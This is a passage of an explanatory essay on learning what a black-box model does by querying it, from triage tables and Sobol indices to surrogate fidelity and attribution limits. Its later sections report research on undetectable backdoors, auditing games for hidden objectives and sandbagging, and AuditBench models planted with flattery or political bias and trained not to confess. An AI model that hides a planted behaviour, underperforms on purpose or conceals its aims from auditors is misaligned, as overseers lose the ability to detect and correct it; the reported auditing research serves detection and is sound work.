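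This weakens Polanyi's objection to questioning models, because people can learn from the queries as examples as well as derive rules from them. The nurse would learn poorly from a million unordered rows, but might learn reasonably well from forty pairs that a good teacher picked from them, starting with the easy ones. The nurse would still be learning from the screen, though, and not from the patient's colour or breathing.

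### A machine that only looks things up

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that how answers come about matters as well as what they are, much as Hoffman had warned about his equations. Block imagines a machine that stores a sensible reply for every conversation it could have within a fixed length of time. The machine could pass for an intelligent person, but it only looks up stored replies.

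A common response is that no such machine could exist. Van Emden and Vellino make this point in *From Chinese Room to Human Window* about John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following instructions. In their simplified version, he looks up each reply in a library. A vocabulary of only 1,024 words allows $1024^{50} = 2^{500}$ sequences of fifty words. Most are nonsense, but if text is three-quarters redundant, as they assume, about $2^{125}$ of them make sense, which is more than $10^{37}$.

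The response fails for small tasks. In 1977 M. R. B. Clarke reported a table of 98,304 entries for playing the chess ending of king and pawn against king perfectly. Van Emden and Vellino agree that a program using this table does no thinking. The triage table is only about ten times as long, so Block is right about triage, and a nurse who gives a perfect answer by looking it up in the table has not shown any understanding. We can learn more by taking the table away, or by asking her about something it has no column for, such as a patient who has just fainted.

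### Michie's human window

Michie used chess endings to ask what form knowledge must take before people can use it. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories wrote a program for king and queen against king and rook that was a table of about 4 million entries. Two masters failed to beat it from winning positions, and neither the program nor Thompson could explain the ideas behind its defence, because it had none that a person could recognise. A player with a printed copy of the table could look up any move but would not learn the reason for it, and nobody could memorise the whole table.

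A program at the other extreme contains only the rules of chess and works out every line of play to the end. It takes up very little memory, and a person can easily check that it is correct. But nobody can carry it out, because human short-term memory fails after a few moves and replies.

Some programs fall between these extremes, storing some knowledge and calculating the rest. Van Emden and Vellino explain the human window as the part of this range where people can understand the method and carry it out. For queen against rook, it might include a method that breaks the game into stages, each with a goal such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. The player remembers a few goals and calculates a few moves towards each.

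A short method can still lie outside the window. Michie describes an experiment by the computer scientist Ross Quinlan on a different ending, king and rook against king and knight. The task was to recognise positions in which the side with the rook can make a move that lets it capture the knight or give checkmate on its next turn, whatever the opponent does in between. Masters can take half a minute over such a position and occasionally get it wrong. Quinlan spent months writing a search program for the task. He also gave 715 examples, described by 49 features, to ID3, his program for learning decision trees, which are branching series of tests that end in an answer. In 34 seconds it produced a tree with 84 tests that was just as accurate and ran five times faster. (The 34 seconds leave out the human work of choosing the features.)

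When researchers showed Quinlan's decision tree to a chess master, he could make no sense of any part of it. This matters for surrogate models because decision trees are a popular way to make a complicated model readable. It's also a problem for Holtzman and colleagues' idea of penalizing a rule for its length. Quinlan's tree would score well because it is tiny compared with a table of millions of positions, even though the master learned nothing from it.

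Michie's remedy was to break a problem into parts that mean something to the expert and to learn a small tree for each. WILLARD, a system for forecasting severe thunderstorms, had thirty such parts, built from about 140 examples out of nine million possible situations. It could explain its reasoning on request, and Michie reports that its forecasts compared favourably with those of the national forecasting centre over a number of cases.

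He also tells of a plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen, who worked with researchers to write down rules for diagnosing 19 soybean diseases. Jacobsen's rules were right on 83% of 376 new cases. Rules that a program had learned from 307 diagnosed plants got all but one of them right. Jacobsen improved his own rules to 93%, then gave up and adopted the program's rules as his reference material.

This is encouraging evidence that experts can use rules a machine has found, though it comes from a man whose laboratory developed commercial software of this kind. The soybean rules also came from confirmed diagnoses, not from another model's answers.

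### Illusions of understanding

Even a suitable method can leave people overconfident. In *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that scientists who rely on AI may produce more and understand less. People may believe they understand something more deeply than they do because a tool gives them good answers about it. They may think they are exploring every possibility when they are exploring only those the tool can handle. They may also assume the tool has no point of view, although its makers and its data have given it one.

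All of these could happen to the nurses. The table is so complete that using it could easily feel like expertise. Its million rows cover every combination of twenty findings but no others, such as the patient's colour. The records used to train the model come from people who reached this hospital, and they reflect the habits of its staff at the time.

But illusions of depth are much older than AI, and researchers know how to expose them. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. Messeri and Crockett's warning is a good reason to distrust what nurses report about their own understanding and to measure what they can do. The narrowness of the questions is harder to fix, because querying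 a model cannot reveal that its designers left something out of the form.

### Three tests

One test of understanding is whether a person can predict new cases. The nurse studies some of the triage model's answers, puts them away, and predicts the triage level for combinations she hasn't seen. She can't look up these answers, so the test avoids the problem raised by Block's machine. Her predictions of the model's answers should be scored separately from her predictions of what happens to patients. Someone who does well only on the first has learned how the model behaves but still lacks Sullivan's link between the model and patient outcomes.

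Another test is whether the nurse acts well without the model. With the computer off and patients still arriving, she has only what she can remember and work out in the time available, as Michie's window requires. Her results should be compared with those of nurses who spent the same hours on the same cases without the model's answers, because practice alone may explain any improvement over her earlier performance. A second round some weeks later would show whether the gain had lasted.

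The hardest test of understanding is whether a person can tell when the model's advice will fail. Van Emden and Vellino retell a case from the 1970s, when the steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept the operators on to step in if something went wrong. The operators could not make sense of what the computer was doing and were tempted to intervene when it was working well. Once they had learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when intervention was necessary.

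A nurse's doubts about a triage model count as understanding only if they fall on the right cases. Suppose the model is right about 90 patients in every 100, and overruling it always turns a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. If she catches 9 of the 10 mistakes but also overrules 18 correct answers, she ends up right about 81 patients, so the 100 patients as a group would have been better off if she had always followed the model.

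## What questions alone can and cannot reveal

The nurses could have a complete table of the triage model's answers only because its form is short. Each extra yes/no finding doubles the number of possible cases, so $n$ findings give $2^n$.

| Findings | Possible cases | A nurse judging one a minute, without a break | A model answering 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,096 | 68 hours | 4 seconds |
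| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 years | 17 minutes |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 2 million years | 35 years |

A thousand copies of the model, each on its own machine, could answer every possible case on the forty-finding form in under two weeks, but adding another twenty findings would multiply the work by a million. Anyone questioning a model with a long form, or a language model that takes a page of text, therefore has to choose which cases to ask about.

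### Why changing one finding at a time is not enough

Changing one finding at a time can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on the starting patient. Suppose the model takes forty findings as input and has a single rule: a patient with both fever and a stiff neck is "immediate", because the two together can mean meningitis, and everyone else is "routine". The obvious way to question it is to start with a healthy patient and tick one box at a time, which takes 41 queries. Ticking fever or stiff neck alone changes nothing, so the questioner concludes that neither matters. If she had started with a patient who had both and unticked one box at a time, she would have concluded that both were essential.

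Ticking boxes two at a time would find this rule, and forty findings form only 780 pairs. But they also form 9,880 sets of three, 658,008 sets of five and about 848 million sets of ten.

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, avoid the dependence on one starting patient by averaging over all of them. Let $Y$ be 1 for "immediate" and 0 for "routine", let $X_i$ be finding $i$, and let $X_{\sim i}$ be all the findings except $i$. The first-order index $S_i$ and the total index $T_i$ are

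$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} \qquad\qquad T_i = \frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

$S_i$ is the share of the output's variation that finding $i$ accounts for by itself. $T_i$ is the share that remains, on average, when we know every other finding, so it also includes $i$'s interactions with the other findings.

Suppose the findings are independent and each is present in half of the patients. Then a quarter of the patients have both fever and a stiff neck, and $\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \tfrac14 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac{3}{16}$.

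- **First-order index of fever.** With fever, the average output is 1/2, and without it the average is 0. The variance of those two averages is 1/16, so $S = \tfrac{1}{16} \div \tfrac{3}{16} = \tfrac13$.
- **Total index of fever.** If the patient has no stiff neck, fever makes no difference and the remaining variance is 0. If she has one, the output depends entirely on fever and the variance is 1/4. The average is 1/8, so $T = \tfrac18 \div \tfrac{3}{16} = \tfrac23$.

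Stiff neck has the same two values. The first-order indices add up to 2/3, and the remaining 1/3 comes from the interaction between the findings. Both total indices include that 1/3, so they add up to more than 1.

We can estimate these numbers with far fewer than a trillion queries by drawing random patients and comparing the answers before and after flipping fever. Here, the answer changes half the time. Testing a thousand such pairs for each of the forty findings would take 80,000 queries, or 80 seconds at the speed in the table. The method is less sensitive when rules require more findings. If a rule required ten findings at once, flipping one of them would change the answer in only one pair in 512.

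The indices also depend on how common the findings are. If fever and stiff neck each occur in 10% of cases, fever's first-order index falls to 0.09 and its total index rises to 0.91, although the rule is the same. The indices don't identify the rule either. With equally likely findings, "fever OR stiff neck" gives the same values as "fever AND stiff neck", and a nurse who confused the two rules would treat many patients wrongly. She would have to look at the four combinations of findings to tell which rule it was.

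### When a few questions are enough

A questioner can do far better if the model has a simple structure. Suppose only five of the forty findings matter, but she doesn't know which. She can query the model on random patients until two get different answers, then change the first patient to match the second on half of the findings where they differ and query again. The new answer identifies a half that must contain a finding that matters. Repeating the process on that half isolates one such finding in at most six more queries.

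She looks for the next finding by drawing pairs of patients who agree on those she has already identified and checking whether any pair still gets different answers. About a thousand queries will usually identify all five findings, and a table of $2^5 = 32$ rows then gives the whole rule.

The computer scientist Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that questions can also recover rules about sequences. Her algorithm, L*, learns a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads each symbol. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describes the two kinds of question it uses. A membership query asks whether the machine accepts a particular sequence. An equivalence query proposes a complete machine and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the algorithm receives a sequence that the two machines classify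 differently.

L* uses membership queries to sort the possible beginnings of a sequence. If adding the same ending to two beginnings produces different answers, the machine must be in a different state after each. Each counterexample reveals at least one state that the learner had missed. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the counterexamples, so L* can feasibly learn a machine with a few dozen states.

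A learned model can answer membership queries, but it can't confirm that a description of it is complete. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) suggested checking the description against random cases instead. If it matches the model on enough of them, it is probably approximately right. She also proved that questioning can be very slow without helpful structure. If exactly one of the $2^n$ cases is special, each "no" rules out only the case queried, so the learner may need $2^n - 1$ queries.

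### Combinations of words

Language models have far more inputs than a triage form, but here too a few combinations of inputs can account for changes in the output. Recent methods look for these combinations by hiding some of the words in a text and recording how the output changes.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Hiding "never" turns the model's verdict from positive to negative. Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" a positive score each and miss that the meaning comes from the pair. SPEX writes the output as a sum over every possible set of words:

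$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

Here $S$ is the set of words left visible, $T$ runs over all sets of words, and $F(T)$ measures how much the set $T$ matters. The fever rule has only four of these terms: one for the average, one for each finding and one for the pair. Each is 1/4 or −1/4, and the squares of the last three are the equal shares of variance we found above.

If nearly all the terms are close to zero, the questioner doesn't have to try every set. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, the kind of scheme that lets a phone recover a message from a noisy signal, to choose which words to hide. Each important combination of words leaves its own pattern across the answers, and decoding that pattern reveals which words are in the combination. The method works on inputs of about 1,000 words or sentences.

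*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for 100 inputs, and presents a method that needs about a tenth as many. When a combination of inputs affected a language model's output, the smaller combinations inside it usually did too. Decision trees build up combinations one input at a time, so a set of trees fitted to the model's answers can find the important combinations with fewer queries.

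Sometimes a person can use the result. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, an altered version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving *away* from the five people on the track. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether "You should not pull the lever" was true. Using SPEX, they found that the two uses of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The model was probably responding to the famous version of the puzzle, and someone who knew this could guess which other altered puzzles it would get wrong.

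These methods assume that few combinations of inputs matter, and SPEX can fail when that assumption is false. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) sampled 20 prompts for each pair of model and dataset and found that a small set of strong combinations dominated the predictions. The theory it cites predicts this only under certain conditions, including that the network does not rely on combinations of very many inputs.

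A short list of combinations may also hold for only one wording. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied multiple-choice questions and measured the effect of each set of words, $I_S$, by adding and subtracting the model's scores with different words hidden. For a pair of words this is

$$I_{\{1,2\}} = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

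The strongest 3% to 5% of these effects were enough to reproduce the model's scores closely. The researchers then made trivial changes to the layout, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In their example cases, 60% to 80% of the strong effects changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when the model's answer stayed the same.

Some of this instability may come from the measurement. Kang and colleagues warn that effects calculated this way can amplify noise, and the calculation for a set of ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 scores. Qin and colleagues treat the effects as the model's detailed reasoning, partly because the full set of effects always reproduces the model's scores exactly. But the full set has as many adjustable numbers as there are scores to match, so it would reproduce any scores. As Hoffman warned about equations that predict a judge, reproducing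 the scores doesn't show that the effects describe how the model reasons.

### Fitting a surrogate

The trees in ProxySPEX are a surrogate model. As in policy capturing, a researcher chooses some cases, records the model's answer to each, and fits the surrogate to those answers. She then measures its fidelity on fresh cases. Butler and colleagues use

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (f - \hat f)^2}{\sum (f - \bar f)^2}$$

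where $f$ is the model's output, $\hat f$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\bar f$ is the average output. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

Researchers can also use queries to find what the surrogate gets wrong. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) fit trees to the model's answers, then estimate the effects of input combinations in the remaining errors and add them back. Across 54 datasets, their method had lower error than ProxySPEX and another leading method. The correction improved estimates for single inputs, and often for pairs, but it could make estimates for larger combinations worse. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for models with fewer than 30 inputs.

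A fidelity score means little unless we know which cases it was computed on. For example, one poor surrogate for the fever rule never flags anybody, and another is the best possible weighted sum of the two findings.

| How often each finding occurs | "Never flag anybody" agrees with the model | $R^2$ of the best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 75% | 0.67 |
| 10% of cases | 99% | 0.18 |

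When both findings are rare, a surrogate that would miss every case of meningitis agrees with the model 99% of the time. On a ward where every patient has both findings, it would never agree with the model. A nurse choosing between surrogates should therefore check how well each one matches the model on the patients she worries about.

Sampling every combination equally has a different problem, because many combinations are impossible. If a form has separate boxes for "under 16", "16 to 65" and "over 65", only three of the eight ways to fill them in describe a real person. With ten such groups of boxes, only about one random form in 18,000 is possible. A surrogate fitted to random forms would mostly describe how the model responds to impossible ones. Hiding words at random has a similar effect, since real reviews aren't missing half their words. Angluin raised this difficulty in 1988, noting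 that a program might struggle to generate realistic X-rays with the particular features needed for a query.

Using only real patients avoids nonsensical cases but can leave questions unanswered. If fever and stiff neck always occurred together in the hospital's records, the surrogates "fever", "stiff neck" and "fever and stiff neck" would all have perfect fidelity on those patients. To distinguish them, someone would have to invent a patient with only one of the findings. A sensible compromise is to start from real patients, change a finding or two, and ask a clinician to discard any impossible cases.

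### Equally accurate models with different reasons

The same overlap between findings affects the model's training. If pale patients are usually sweating too, one training run might produce a model that relies on sweating and another a model that relies on pallor. Both could be equally accurate on the hospital's patients.

Different models can fit the same data with about the same error. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. He trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error. With decision trees, removing a random 2% or 3% of the training data could produce quite a different tree that was almost as accurate.

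Breiman's medical example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables to predict who would survive. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, singled out variables 12 and 17. Either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3%, and using both was no better, because they were highly correlated and carried nearly the same information. In an earlier analysis, researchers had repeatedly resampled the data, found that no variable appeared in more than 60% of the resulting models, and concluded that the chosen variables could not be taken too seriously. Breiman's explanation for the inconsistency was that whenever one of the pair got into a model, the other tended to be left out.

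Questioning can reveal which sign a particular model relies on, because a counterfactual pair can differ in sweating while pallor stays the same. But the nurse wants to know which sign to look for in a patient, and the model's reliance on one sign over the other may be an accident of the training run. Rudin (2025) restates the consequence for statisticians in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*: when many different models are equally good, the data can't show which of them generated it.

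*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs overlap in this way, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts sweating first for one model and pallor first for the other, so it changes with the training run and is not stable. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models unless it puts neither sign first, which makes it incomplete. The incomplete ranking is probably the most useful for the nurse, since "sweating or pallor" is good advice if the two really are interchangeable.

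### Scores for single findings

Many explanation tools reduce a model's answer to one score per input, called a feature attribution. SHAP, one of the most popular, compares the patient with a baseline group and divides the difference in output among her findings. For the fever rule, if each finding is present in half the baseline group, the average output is 1/4 and a healthy patient's output is 0. SHAP therefore divides −1/4 equally, giving "no fever" and "no stiff neck" −1/8 each. A nurse might read this as meaning that a fever would raise the patient's urgency, but a fever alone would not.

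Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such misreadings are unavoidable for a broad class of methods. The class includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common tool. Its methods have two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output for the baseline.
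- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would have had alone.

Suppose a nurse wants to know whether a slightly higher temperature would raise or lower a patient's urgency. For any score that temperature might receive, there is a model with that score in which urgency rises near the patient's temperature, and another with the same score in which it falls. This is possible because the score also depends on what the model does at temperatures far from hers. Any test that uses only the score must therefore satisfy

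$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

in the worst case, where sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Tossing a coin does equally well.

The theorem needs inputs that can take many values, such as temperature or blood pressure, and a model flexible enough to behave differently in different ranges. It doesn't cover a form with only yes/no findings, though the fever example shows that scores can mislead there too. The theorem also describes the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on five tables of data and three sets of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at small changes around the case sometimes did much better on the tables, but they were no better than guessing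 on images.

One remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and query the model directly. In one example, the question is whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 queries will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits narrow questions. For instance, checking whether a patient would still be rated "immediate" without the stiff neck takes only one more query.

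### Behaviour that rarely appears

Suppose a nurse tests the triage model on $n$ random patients and it never does something she fears, such as sending a patient with chest pain home. If the true rate of that mistake is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give her a 5% chance of seeing none satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

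For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the upper limit at 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

After 3,000 clean trials, the mistake could still affect one patient in 1,000, or 60 people a year in a department with 60,000 arrivals. A million clean trials lower that limit to three in a million, but on a form with forty findings, that could still include more than three million possible patients. The limit applies only to patients drawn the same way as the test cases. Testing a million random forms reveals little about a winter flu outbreak, and a thousand near-copies of one patient don't count as a thousand independent trials.

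A questioner can do better than random sampling if nearby inputs give clues to the behaviour. For example, if chest pain raises the model's urgency score slightly and adding sweating raises it further, she can follow the increases to the combination that matters. Angluin's lock gives no such clues. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses digital signatures to prove that whoever trains a model can plant behaviour that no efficient black-box test will find.

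## Experiments in which the right answer is known

An undetectable backdoor is an extreme case. To find out how well questioners do on more ordinary black boxes, researchers use boxes whose contents they already know and compare the questioners' conclusions with those contents.

### Working out the rule in a box

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of black box and asked GPT-4o to work out the rule inside each one.

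| Kind of box | What a query does | What GPT-4o has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Gives the box a list of whole numbers and gets the program's output | The program, such as "return the third number" |
| Formal language | Gives the box a string of letters, which it accepts or rejects | The rule for allowed strings, such as "some As, then the same number of Bs" |
| Equation | Gives the box two baskets of goods and learns which has the higher value $U$ | The weights $a_i$ and the exponent $r$ in $U = \left(\sum_i a_i x_i^r\right)^{1/r}$, where $x_i$ is the amount of good $i$ |

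In the observation-only condition, GPT-4o saw up to 100 random examples of the box's behaviour and then had to state the rule. In the intervention condition, it saw ten examples and then had up to 50 rounds to send its own queries or test its predictions. Another version of GPT-4o compared each stated program or language rule with the true one and marked it out of 10. For the equations, the score depended on how close the numbers were.

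Geng and colleagues also ran Bayesian learners on the same examples. These start with a probability for every candidate rule $H$, with simpler rules usually ranked higher, and update it on the data $D$:

$$P(H \mid D) \propto P(D \mid H)\,P(H)$$

The comparison is a hard one for GPT-4o, because the true rule is assumed to be among the Bayesian learner's candidates from the start.

With random examples, GPT-4o started ahead of the Bayesian learners on the programs and languages, but it stopped improving after about ten examples while they kept getting better. Some of its mistakes were basic. For the program that returns the third number in a list, it proposed sorting the list and returning the third smallest. The first example ruled this out, because the program returned 5 for the list 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51, whose third smallest number is 51. Two people examined 20 program failures and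 20 equation failures, and judged that 17 of the program failures came from making the rule too complicated and 16 of the equation failures came from neglecting the data.

GPT-4o did better on all three kinds of box when it could choose its own queries. In one case the box allowed some As, then the same number of Bs, then twice as many Cs. GPT-4o first guessed that the numbers of As and Bs could differ, but the box rejected its test string ABBBCCCC, and after a few more tests it found the right rule. Stopping every five queries to analyse the results raised its score further, from 43.4 to 50.8 (out of 100) on programs and from 24.1 to 34.7 on languages.

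The advantage of choosing queries doesn't seem to come mainly from their being more informative than random ones. When GPT-4o received the queries and answers from an earlier run without the reasoning behind them, it did worse than when it chose the queries itself. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, also gained little from GPT-4o's queries and did better with its own. Geng and colleagues point to similar findings in people, who benefit less from experiments that somebody else chose. If that holds for nurses, they may learn less from a log of another person's queries to the triage model than from an hour of asking their own.

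Choosing queries didn't help, however, with a fourth kind of box, a board game in which each query required a whole board position and a move. Geng and colleagues also scored GPT-4o on predicting the box's answers, and these scores did not always track its scores for describing the rule. A questioner can therefore look better or worse depending on whether it is tested on predicting answers or explaining the rule.

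Newer models do much better than GPT-4o on at least some problems of this kind. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained small neural networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Some of the data contained an invented relationship, such as a risk that starts to climb once a laboratory value passes 6. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could run code to query the networks, recovered the relationship in all 12 runs with queries alone and in all 27 runs in which it could also see the weights. It raised no false alarms on networks trained without an invented relationship. For these networks, running code mattered far more than seeing the weights. When Astra had the weights but couldn't run code, it became unreliable on a network of only 3,457 weights.

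### The map inside a taxi model

A model can also give excellent answers without having learned the structure that produced its training data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with taxi routes in Manhattan. They represented the streets as a network of 4,580 intersections, generated routes across it, and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a string of compass directions. They then trained neural networks of the kind used in language models to predict the next direction, without giving them a map.

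By the usual measures, the networks had learned the city's streets. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal. One network, trained on the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of endpoints.

Vafa and colleagues show why legal next steps are weak evidence that a model tracks the state of a game. Their example is a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random uses no information about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal because a column is almost never full.

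A better test uses the same idea as L*, Angluin's algorithm for learning automata by asking questions. If two routes bring a taxi to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, every continuation that is possible after one is possible after the other. Let $L(s)$ be the set of continuations that the network allows after route $s$, meaning that it gives every step a probability above 1%. For two routes $s_1$ and $s_2$ that reach the same place, a network with a coherent map should give

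$$L(s_1) = L(s_2)$$

For routes that reach different places, let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that are really possible after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. The network's recall is the share of these that it gets right:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (L(s_1) \setminus L(s_2))|}{|B|}$$

The researchers applied the same tests to two networks that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, one from championship games and the other from computer-generated ones. They also tried detours, in which each move the network chose had some chance of being replaced with a random legal one, and the network had to carry on from there.

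| Training data | Recognises the same place or position | Recall for different ones | Valid routes or games, no detours | Valid with a 10% chance of a detour at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Taxi: shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Taxi: random routes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |
| Othello: championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 5% |
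| Othello: computer-generated games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

When each step had a 1% chance of a detour, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 40 steps, so only about a third of the test routes would have included a detour. A single detour therefore seems to have usually been enough to make a route invalid.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Their procedure used real streets where possible and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting maps had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing the city. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

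The map is striking, but it's a poor guide to how a network will behave. The most prominent map came from the network trained on random routes, which handled detours very well. The same-place test is also strict, because two routes fail if even one of 30 sampled continuations is allowed after only one of them. The detour results are better evidence of a practical problem.

The training data seem to explain much of the difference. Shortest routes and championship games include only positions that good drivers and good players get into, so a network trained on them sees no examples of recovering from a bad position. The random-route network had about thirty times as many routes to learn from as the shortest-route network, but quantity alone is an unlikely explanation, because the network trained on simulated traffic had ten times as many and did no better. A triage model trained only on the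 records of a well-run department might have the same weakness, and ordinary test patients would not expose it.

Later work found a similar gap in physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. The network predicted the orbits well, but when they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation.

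### Hunting for a planted fault

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to find out what it is. The best-known early game was *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic. Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the hidden behaviour, which was to aim for answers that the scoring systems would rate highly. The fourth team could only send queries, and it failed. In another 2025 game, *Auditing games for sandbagging*, query access wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

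Four teams are too few to compare methods, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an investigator model. This is an AI model that designs queries, runs them on another model and reports what it finds. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The investigator, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An examination counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

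With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three other ways of querying a model made almost no difference at first:

- writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting it continue
- having the model write the user's next message
- giving the model plain text to continue, with no chat format

The investigator often ignored these tools or used them badly. When a second AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts for each tool and returned all the answers together, the success rates rose to 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0%.

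One model with a planted behaviour praised the work of Anthropic researchers and treated everybody else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this in ordinary chat. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies, which revealed the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model.

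Tools that look inside the model were less useful than the best query tools. On the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One tool, which alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3% because the model confessed to faults it didn't have and the investigator pursued them. On the hardest targets, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

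Access to the weights may still be useful despite these results. Marks's human teams did well with the weights and training data, and a stronger investigator might make better use of internal tools. The investigator sometimes had the evidence and still drew the wrong conclusion. For example, summaries of one model's conversations plainly described its growing enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook this for flattery.

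### An audit of medical models

Liu and Yang (2026) ran an audit much closer to the nurses' problem in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They used records from a large trial of stroke patients to train eight models that predicted death or disability from 25 clinical findings. They made three faulty copies of each model. One underestimated the risk for a particular group, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value, such as a certain age. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times using only queries.

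GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same model, in which the researchers had reversed the weakest risk factor. The researchers also wrote a script to find the faults, knowing what kinds to look for, and it found all 24. GPT-6 Astra's instructions described the same three kinds of fault, so the experiment can't show how well it would find a fault of an unexpected kind.

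It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of those that failed described something real but small, but about 15% of the 1,089 described something they could not find in the model. Even on the eight models with no planted fault, it listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs. A nurse who received such a list would still have to decide which problems mattered.

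GPT-6 Astra also wrote a surrogate for each model. On later patients, the surrogates had an average $R^2$ of 0.976 against the models they described, compared with 0.959 for one that an analyst fitted. But GPT-6 Astra's typical surrogate had 128 terms and the analyst's had 42, both too many for a nurse to memorize.

The audit also tested whether a model can reveal something new about patients. In the eight fault-free models, GPT-6 Astra reported 601 relationships that weren't on a list of established risk factors. The researchers checked each one against data from patients who joined the trial later.

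| Source of the relationships | Held in later patients | Held, among those that first passed a check on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's reading of the models | 11% | 33% |
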